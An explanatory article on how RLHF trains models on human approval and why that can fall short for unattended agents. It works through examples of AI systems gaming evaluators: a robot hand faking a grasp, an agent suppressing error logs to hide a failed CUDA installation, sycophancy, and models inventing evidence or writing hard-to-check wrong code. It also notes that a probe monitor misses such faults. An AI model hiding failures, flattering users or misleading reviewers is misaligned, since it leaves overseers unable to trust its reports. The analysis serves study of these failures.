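# Training on human approval and the demands of unattended operation

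## What is training on human feedback, and what is unattended operation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. AI companies have used RLHF on ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, among others. Models trained this way now also work as agents, taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or changing records. Some businesses let those actions take effect without anyone checking them first.

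The claim at issue is that a model trained to earn good ratings may still be unfit to run unchecked. One reason to take it seriously is that the reward model learns from human approval, which can differ from the output's actual quality, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A person who reads the output before using it may notice the difference, but in unattended operation the output takes effect without anyone reading it first.

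### Where the method came from

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error against a numerical reward, which is hard to specify for many tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern solution to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the approach work with large neural networks. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which clip was better, and trained the system on a reward fitted to the answers. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Other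 researchers applied the method to text, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to the broad mix of requests that customers typed into OpenAI's test interface, producing InstructGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from small changes in how it collected the data. Training in 2026 mixes human ratings with automatic checks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists preference training alongside imitation of examples and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which a program computes from a test suite or a known answer.

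### How the training works

Lambert treats the InstructGPT recipe as the foundation of later recipes. OpenAI's team began with GPT-3, which could continue a text but often didn't do what the user asked. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This gave them a starting model that at least attempted the task.

To collect feedback, the team then sampled between four and nine outputs for each prompt. The outputs could differ because a language model picks its words by probability. An evaluator (the person who rates outputs during training) ranked them from best to worst. The team preferred rankings to single pairs because a ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. This stage used about 33,000 prompts. Asking for comparisons instead of scores goes back to Christiano and colleagues,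 who found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

The next step is to fit the reward model, a second language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, ties these numbers to the evaluators' choices:

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

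Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If two draft replies to a customer have rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that an evaluator prefers the first. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every reward would change no prediction. A high reward therefore means that an output would probably win a comparison against its alternatives, not that it meets an absolute standard of quality.

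Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the evaluator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the evaluator preferred the first draft and 1.31 if the evaluator preferred the second. If the evaluator preferred the second, the update narrows the gap between the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues added a correction that assumes a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one option is obviously better.

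To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues trained them on some of their evaluators and held out the others. The models predicted the choices of the evaluators they were trained on 72% of the time and those of the others 70% of the time. Evaluators agreed with one another at a similar rate, about 73%. These figures all measure agreement with a person's preference, not how often the preferred output was correct.

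In the last step the reward model takes over from the evaluators. The model being trained, which the field calls the policy, receives a prompt and writes an output; the reward model scores it; and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely in future. The quantity that the algorithm tries to maximise, on average over prompts x and outputs y, is

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

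The first term is the reward. In the second, π(y | x) is the probability the policy now gives the output, and π₀(y | x) is the probability the starting model gave it. The average of the logarithm over outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient β determines how strongly the objective penalizes drifting from the starting model, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model and leaves less room to pursue reward.

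InstructGPT used β = 0.02. Suppose an output is 200 tokens (word fragments) long, and the policy has made each token twice as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is 0.02 × 200 × log 2, or about 2.8. To offset this penalty, the output's reward must be about 2.8 higher than that of an output whose probability has not changed. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an output with that much more reward would win 94% of comparisons with the other.

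The penalty is there because a reward model is only trustworthy for outputs that resemble the ones people compared. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training is one remedy, and the penalty is another. But the penalty measures distance from the starting model, not error, so if the starting model often made some mistake, the policy can keep making it without being penalized.

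### What the evaluator sees, and when

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Evaluators saw a customer's instruction and an output, rated the output's overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction. On a second screen, they ranked the outputs side by side. They had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what the customer wanted, and they did not know where the output would appear. To limit costs, most comparisons had only one evaluator.

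Evaluators may also have little time. In the video experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors took an average of three to five seconds to compare clips lasting one or two seconds. Ranking several passages of text surely takes longer, but the economics are similar. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators often earn a fixed sum per example, which encourages them to cut corners, and that a limited budget makes it costly to include long conversations in the data.

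For unattended use, the timing of the rating matters more than its speed, because the rating comes before anyone has acted on the output. In InstructGPT's training, each episode, or unit of trial and error, consisted of one prompt and one response, and it ended when the reward model scored the response. If a draft message tells a customer that a shop will refund $40, an evaluator can judge whether it is polite, clear and consistent with the returns policy quoted in the prompt, but not whether the customer sent the goods back or the shop already paid last week. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the evaluator sees only part of what the model did or caused.

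Early in the project, OpenAI's team asked evaluators to mark potentially harmful outputs, but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions that evaluators could answer from the output itself, such as whether it contained violent content or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant.

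What a good rating means also depends on the instructions evaluators receive. When collecting training labels, the InstructGPT team told evaluators to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed that order for the final evaluations. The team also told evaluators to reward humility about uncertain matters, and suspected this was partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers.

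The method worked very well by its own standard, human approval. Evaluators preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of the gain was in accuracy. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Any claim about unattended operation must therefore allow that this training improves models in some ways. A 21% rate is a large improvement for a person who reads the summary with the original at hand, but it is still poor for a program that acts on the summary.

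### Assistance, automation and unattended operation

In assistance, a person stays involved in the work and decides what to do with the system's output. A clerk handling a shop's returns asks a model to draft a refund, checks the draft against the order, corrects the amount and approves it. In automation, the system's output is the final action. A customer fills in a form, the model accepts the claim, and the shop's payment system pays at once. In unattended operation, the system's actions take effect without a person checking them first. For example, an agent might work through the day's returns overnight, looking up orders, paying refunds, changing stock records and writing to customers. The last two terms overlap, since nobody checks the instant refund either. But automation describes what the output does, while unattended operation describes the conditions in which the system runs, often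 for many steps in a row.

In standard RLHF, Lambert explains, the response has no influence on which prompt comes next, although developers can extend the method to longer exchanges. The overnight agent works through many steps, and its actions affect what it meets later. If it wrongly marks an order as returned at the third step, it may find that false record at the ninth and pay a refund because of it. The shop needs such an agent to be reliable, meaning that it behaves consistently, robustly, predictably and safely, and a good average score does not guarantee this.

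The "human" in "human feedback" is the evaluator, who rates outputs during training. A different person, the reviewer, checks an output in use, before it takes effect. The clerk in the returns department is a reviewer, and she can open the order record, telephone the warehouse and refuse that one payment. The evaluator usually has only the text, and the evaluator's approval is used to train a reward model, which then scores many outputs that no person reads. InstructGPT's final stage ran for 256,000 episodes on prompts without any human labels. Kaufmann and colleagues regard this as a practical strength, since people do not have to be continuously present during training.

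An evaluator's mistakes can also spread further than a reviewer's. A reviewer who approves a wrong refund lets one wrong refund through. An evaluator who approves a wrong answer has little effect alone, but if other evaluators make the same mistake, training makes answers of that kind more likely wherever the model runs. When the model is assisting someone, a reviewer may still catch those answers. The overnight agent has no reviewer, only whatever fixed limits the shop has set, such as a maximum refund. The evaluators who shaped its behaviour approved other outputs earlier and never saw this customer's order.

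## Why does this training reward what looks good to the evaluator?

Evaluators can rate only what they see of an agent's work, so training favours whatever looks good to them. In 2017, OpenAI used human feedback to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators rated honestly, but a real grasp and a well-placed hand looked the same on camera and received the same approval. OpenAI dealt with this case by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. In *Learning from human preferences*, it warned that the method works only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct.

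### What happened and what the evaluator infers

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out when this kind of failure must occur. In their model, an agent passes through a sequence of states, such as "drivers installed" or "installation failed". Each state has a reward that reflects what the evaluator actually wants, and the sum of the rewards along a sequence s is its return, G(s). The true objective, J, is the expected return of what happened:

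J(π) = average of G(s) over the sequences that policy π produces

Under partial observability, the evaluator has only observations of the states, such as the lines of a log file, and several sequences may leave the same log. The evaluator therefore forms a belief about which of them occurred, and estimates the return by averaging G over that belief. This estimate is G_obs(s), and its average over the same sequences is

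J_obs(π) = average of G_obs(s) over the sequences that policy π produces

The probability that the evaluator prefers one log to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with G_obs in place of the reward. Standard RLHF fits its reward to these choices as if the evaluator had seen the events themselves and not just the logs. The fitted reward therefore reproduces G_obs instead of G, and the policy that scores best on it has the highest J_obs.

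A sequence can look better or worse than it was. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error E⁺ as the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error E⁻ as the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging each over the sequences a policy produces gives the policy's own two errors. They then define two ways for a policy to go wrong, each relative to some reference policy:

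- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower J.

A policy with deceptive inflation gains approval by making its work look better than it was. A policy with overjustification corrects an unfairly low impression but gives up more to do so than the correction is worth. "Deceptive" here means that the policy systematically causes false beliefs because doing so raises its score; it doesn't imply intention.

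The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If one policy is best by J but not by J_obs, and another is best by J_obs but not by J, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

The proof needs only one identity. For any single sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero and the other is the size of the gap. Averaged over a policy's sequences, overestimation minus underestimation therefore equals J_obs − J. Between the truly best policy and the one that RLHF selects, J_obs rises and J falls, so this difference grows. Either overestimation has increased, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or underestimation has decreased, which together with the lower J is overjustification.

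The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how common or how large they are. It also assumes ideal optimisation on unlimited comparisons, and leaves out the penalty that keeps a real policy near its starting model. But it assumes an evaluator who knows exactly what they want and weighs the possibilities consistently, so it shows the problem doesn't depend on careless rating. It also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

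### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, attempt CUDA with normal logging, or attempt it with a short added instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not error messages are discarded.

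Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −(5 + r), where r is how much the evaluator minds the concealment. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p.

Suppose the installation fails. With normal logging the evaluator sees the error and puts the return at 1 − 5 = −4. With errors suppressed, the log contains the drivers and nothing about CUDA, which is also what it would contain if the agent had stopped after the drivers. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they assign to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. They then estimate the return as

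(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

The open and the suppressed attempt differ only when the installation fails, so suppression earns more approval exactly when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4. That gives

h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r = 1, suppression gives the agent an advantage until the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a log without a CUDA message conceals a failure. An evaluator who is 60% sure still rewards concealment, because the 40% chance of an innocent explanation outweighs the small extra penalty. If r = 5, the threshold is 50%, and if r = 0, only certainty removes the advantage. The agent's chance of success doesn't affect the threshold, but it does determine how often the agent has a failure to hide.

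With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the three policies compare as follows.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value J | J_obs at 50% suspicion | J_obs at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Attempt CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, RLHF selects suppression, which is worth half a point less than the open attempt but looks a full point better. At 90%, it selects the open attempt, which really is the best policy. When Lang and colleagues trained a small system on the choices of a simulated evaluator, it switched between the two behaviours at exactly the threshold given by the formula. This confirms the algebra, but evidence on how real evaluators respond has to come from experiments with people.

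### When suspicion makes things worse

Making evaluators more suspicious can also lead RLHF to select a worse policy. The table doesn't show this because it covers only cases where installing CUDA is worth attempting. If the chance of success falls to 10%, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, for a true value of 1. An evaluator with 90% suspicion thinks the resulting log probably conceals a failed attempt, and values the policy at −4.4. The same evaluator correctly values an open attempt at CUDA at −2.5. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt, even though it will probably fail, because it shows the evaluator that the agent isn't hiding a failure.

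Unnecessary logging can have the same cause. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library. The default settings log only errors, so the log looks the same whether the agent installed NumPy successfully or never tried. A "verbose" setting also records success, but in a long printout that the evaluator would prefer not to read. Installing NumPy adds 5 to the reward, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and the printout subtracts r. The evaluator's trust, t, is the probability they assign to a successful installation under the default settings when the log doesn't mention NumPy.

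Let p = 0.5 and r = 1 again, with values counted from the point where Python is in place. The quiet installation is truly best, at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. The verbose one is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and doing nothing is worth 0. But the evaluator credits an agent that does nothing with 5t. If t is above 30%, this exceeds 1.5, and RLHF selects an agent that skips the installation. If t is below 30%, it selects verbose logging.

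The evaluator never rates the quiet installation highest, whatever its level of trust, because the installation looks the same as doing nothing when it succeeds and worse when it fails. Adjusting the evaluator's trust therefore only replaces verbosity with idleness, or the reverse. Idleness is the worse fault, since the idle agent loses all 2 points and the verbose agent loses half a point.

A shop can tolerate an overnight agent that writes long reports on returns that went smoothly. But if the agent has learned that omitting error messages earns approval, the shop's owner may find out about a failed refund only when the customer complains.

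### What would remove the gap

If the evaluator observes every state, only one sequence of states fits what they saw, so G_obs equals G and J_obs equals J. The same policy is then best by both measures.

The gap also disappears if the evaluator sees little but knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about how the environment behaves. Such an evaluator still overrates some sequences and underrates others, but the errors cancel on average because their beliefs match how often the policy produces each sequence. They could even rate the policy correctly without observing anything, by calculating its expected return. An evaluator who knows that the agent always suppresses errors treats a log without a CUDA message as a failure, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and training makes it even less realistic because the policy keeps changing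 while people rate it.

In both cases, only the evaluator's knowledge has changed, while the evaluator's wishes and the training algorithm have stayed the same. The fault therefore comes from limited judgement rather than from human feedback as such, which is why some proposed remedies aim to show evaluators more information.

Rating more cleverly can't always make up for what evaluators don't know. Lang and colleagues describe an agent with three options, A, B and C. C is the best, but B looks identical to it, and an attempt at C occasionally ends in A. Training selects B if the evaluator favours the appearance that B and C share, because B always produces it, and selects A if the evaluator favours A. No pattern of ratings would make training prefer C.

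Another approach corrects for the evaluator's ignorance afterwards, without reducing it. If the developers knew which beliefs the evaluator forms from each log, they could look for a reward that explains the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true return, up to an irrelevant constant, only when no ambiguity remains. There is ambiguity when two different return functions would lead the evaluator to make exactly the same choices, so that no amount of feedback could separate them.

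The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the feedback fits a value of 10 for each, but it also fits 0 for success without suppression and 20 for success with it. A policy trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors even though the developers had modelled the evaluator perfectly. In the NumPy example, the other comparisons remove this ambiguity.

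Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four settings of these two examples, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the algorithm knew. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The corrected version found it in three and failed in a CUDA setting where ambiguity remained. One of the three successes was also in a CUDA setting with ambiguity, and the researchers attributed it to luck. If there is no ambiguity, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But outside toy examples, nobody has a list of what each evaluator would conclude from each log, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated environment.

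### When the reward model is wrong about approval

The argument so far assumes that the reward model predicts approval perfectly. A real reward model makes mistakes, and training a policy to score highly also favours outputs that the model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They call it over-optimisation when raising the learned reward further makes performance on the real objective worse.

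Measuring this with people would have taken too many ratings, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In both, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, so that d measures how far optimisation has gone. The gold score then followed these curves:

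best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β (unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the training objective) describes how quickly the gain wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 outputs. Picking from many more would make the choice worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

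Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall in quality. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, about half of any gain in the score is real, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will eventually produce answers much longer than is useful.

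Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. The penalty for drifting from the starting model acted like stopping the training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty did not raise the gold score, though the team warned that this result could depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods with no separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. It is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this amount without finding an explicit law for its effect.

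A more recent experiment shows that a reward model's score can rise without the answers improving. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected outputs in some share of them, then used each model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were swapped, they carried no information about which answer people preferred, and the chosen answers scored no better than random picks on a reward model trained on clean labels. The corrupted model's own score still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of two, whatever the numbers measure. The usual check on a reward model, how often it agrees with people's choices, was a poor way to detect lower levels of corruption. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced agreement by less than one percentage point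 in the smaller of Wu's two models.

Over-optimisation and the robot hand are separate problems. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out cases where evaluators choose something that only appears to match their intent, and they cite the hand as the example. The difference matters because evaluators can recognise an over-optimised output. They mark down an absurdly long answer, and a reward model trained on the new comparisons learns from this. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds with fresh feedback raises the final gold score by β·d·log k, if the coefficients stay constant from round to round. With the robot hand, evaluators giving fresh feedback on footage from the same angle would have approved the same trick again.

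### How a small preference for agreement grows

A slight preference for agreement among evaluators is enough to cause sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. This can happen without a hidden event or a faulty reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the condition under which training increases sycophancy.

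They start from the ideal solution of the RLHF objective. With the penalty coefficient β from the training objective, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty gives each output the probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Training multiplies the starting probability of every output by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. On prompts where the user states something false, each answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. Training makes agreement more common exactly when, across the starting model's answers, those that agree have a higher average weight than those that correct. When optimisation is weak, this happens if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

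Suppose a starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. By the Bradley–Terry formula, evaluators then prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, a fairly mild bias. With that same bias, the ideal policy agrees 29% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.25, and 97% at β = 0.1. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. They also depend on the starting model being unsure. If it almost never agrees with a certain false claim, the same bias produces much less agreement.

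Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the evaluators. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that evaluators prefer the agreeing one, then average over the pairs. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the mean reward is higher for agreeing answers exactly when this average is positive.

A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee that optimisation will make agreement more common. Say evaluators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten, but the tenth correction is so clear that they prefer it 99% of the time. Overall they choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it is slightly negative, about −0.09, so weak optimisation makes agreement less common. Strong optimisation can make agreement more common even when the mean reward favours correction,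 if a few agreeing answers have extremely high rewards.

To test how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the team added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On the rest, the correcting answers scored higher, so preference training also works against sycophancy much of the time. The team then applied best-of-n sampling. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher mean reward and fell on the others. Across the full set of prompts, a model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

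The theory assumes that evaluators are biased but doesn't explain why. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an evaluator may favour an answer because it seems supportive, even when the evaluator doesn't share the user's belief. Another possibility is that the evaluator holds the same mistaken belief and takes the correction for an error. This would be another case of limited judgement, about facts rather than hidden events. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though the researchers offer this only as a conjecture. Users' thumbs-up ratings would be a good way to test it, because the person who made the mistake also judges the correction.

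## How much does approval rise without correctness?

To measure the gap between approval and correctness, researchers need tasks with known answers, so that they can count approved and correct outputs separately. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used reading questions and programming problems. After reinforcement learning, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The study directly tests whether approval can rise without correctness, but critics who later examined the code found that the model could rarely have worked out the answer in the reading task.

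### Counting approved and correct outputs

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined each right answer. Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

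Both starting models had 7 billion parameters. The team first trained Llama 2 to imitate people's answers and arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder to imitate reference programs. Then they ran reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model that had learned from people's judgements of earlier arguments about QuALITY questions.
- Also for reading, a general reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
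- For programming, a stand-in for human judgement, which rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests.

The team chose the stand-in after a pilot study in which people checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The stand-in's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

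To measure approval, the team hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge answers in the reading task, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. They evaluated the finished models and played no part in training them, so their position was close to a reviewer's. Ordinary rating work rarely offers conditions as good as theirs. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, with a tool for running their own tests. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct verdicts, and the team had already screened out people who were careless or agreed with everything.

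| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it isn't affected by changes in which questions the model failed. Even before RLHF, people approved between 30% and 47% of these wrong outputs. In the task-specific setting, 58.5% of verdicts after RLHF were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing with two options per question.

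The rise in approval understates how much people's judgement deteriorated. Suppose about half of the reading answers were wrong, and the questions that both versions got wrong were typical. The higher false positive rate with the task-specific reward would then have raised overall approval by about 12 points. It rose by only 6, so people must also have rejected more of the correct answers.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading settings, and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. Evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before RLHF).

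As a control, the team also trained a model with correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less. On the reading questions, the explanations became unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and many evaluators said they were unsure. Software that uses only the answer would work better with this model, but a developer who went by human approval might not choose it.

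### How wrong outputs won approval

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it invented afterward was more convincing. On one question about open-access publishing, the trained model defended a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Sometimes the model quoted real lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so checking the quotation didn't expose the error. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other, which people noticed. Its arguments were more consistent after RLHF.

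In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, only the starting model's program failed the evaluator's checks, although it passed 58.3% of the full APPS tests and the trained model's program passed 26.8%. The trained model's code had fewer helper functions and more branching, which made it harder to follow, so people had to rely on tests instead of reading it. It also had fewer of the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

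After RLHF, more evaluators approved wrong answers on the reading task with full confidence. On the programming task, the increase in mistaken approvals came mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because evaluators knew the problems were hard.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe identifies flawed programs almost perfectly when they come from a model deliberately trained to write them, but theirs did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. A monitor that detects deliberately trained faults may therefore miss the faults that ordinary training produces.

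### What the model could read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment and found two serious problems with the reading task. First, the code cut the model's input to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the shortened passages as containing too little information to settle the question. Second, the reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Without the passage, they couldn't check a quotation or tell whether the answer was right.

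A model in this position can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model in the general-reward setting. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 couldn't process texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. Their appendix gives a different range, 36% to 70%, but the improvement is large either way.

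This rerun casts doubt on the reading result but doesn't fully explain it. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but their further test doesn't support that. When they put the missing-text problems back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must account for part of the difference. The researchers could do only a few runs, since each took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and they didn't separate these causes.

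The rerun also didn't include the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. If people approved 70% of them, as in the original experiment, they would approve a wrong answer in about 20% of all cases, since 28% of answers were wrong. The figure after training in the original experiment was 35%. Before training in the rerun, 51% of answers were wrong, and if people approved 47% of those, the figure would have been 24%. Wrong answers can therefore become harder to spot while fewer of them get past a reviewer overall.

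Wen and colleagues told the critics that the reward models' limits were intentional, since real evaluators often lack the time or information to check an answer. This is a fair defence of hiding the passage from the reward model, although the judges in the earlier work they cite had other help, including a tool that marked genuine quotations. It is a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, because an evaluator's lack of time doesn't prevent that model from reading its source. The published paper didn't mention the shortened passages and presented the setup as standard practice.

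The programming result is more reliable. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun any of this training. The result is limited as evidence about RLHF because the reward came from two simple tests. The experiment shows that optimising against a weak automatic check can produce programs that also fool people, whose own checks are weak in a similar way, but it doesn't show that training on people's ratings of programs would have the same effect.

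The evaluators' error rate is still firmly established. Paid and screened people with several minutes per output approved a large share of wrong outputs, and training made those outputs more convincing. But the reading experiment gives little idea of how often normal training, in which the model can read the material it needs, would produce such a model.

### Ratings given before the purchase

People often rate advice before they act on it, so their approval may also not reflect its consequences. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects a shopping assistant. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

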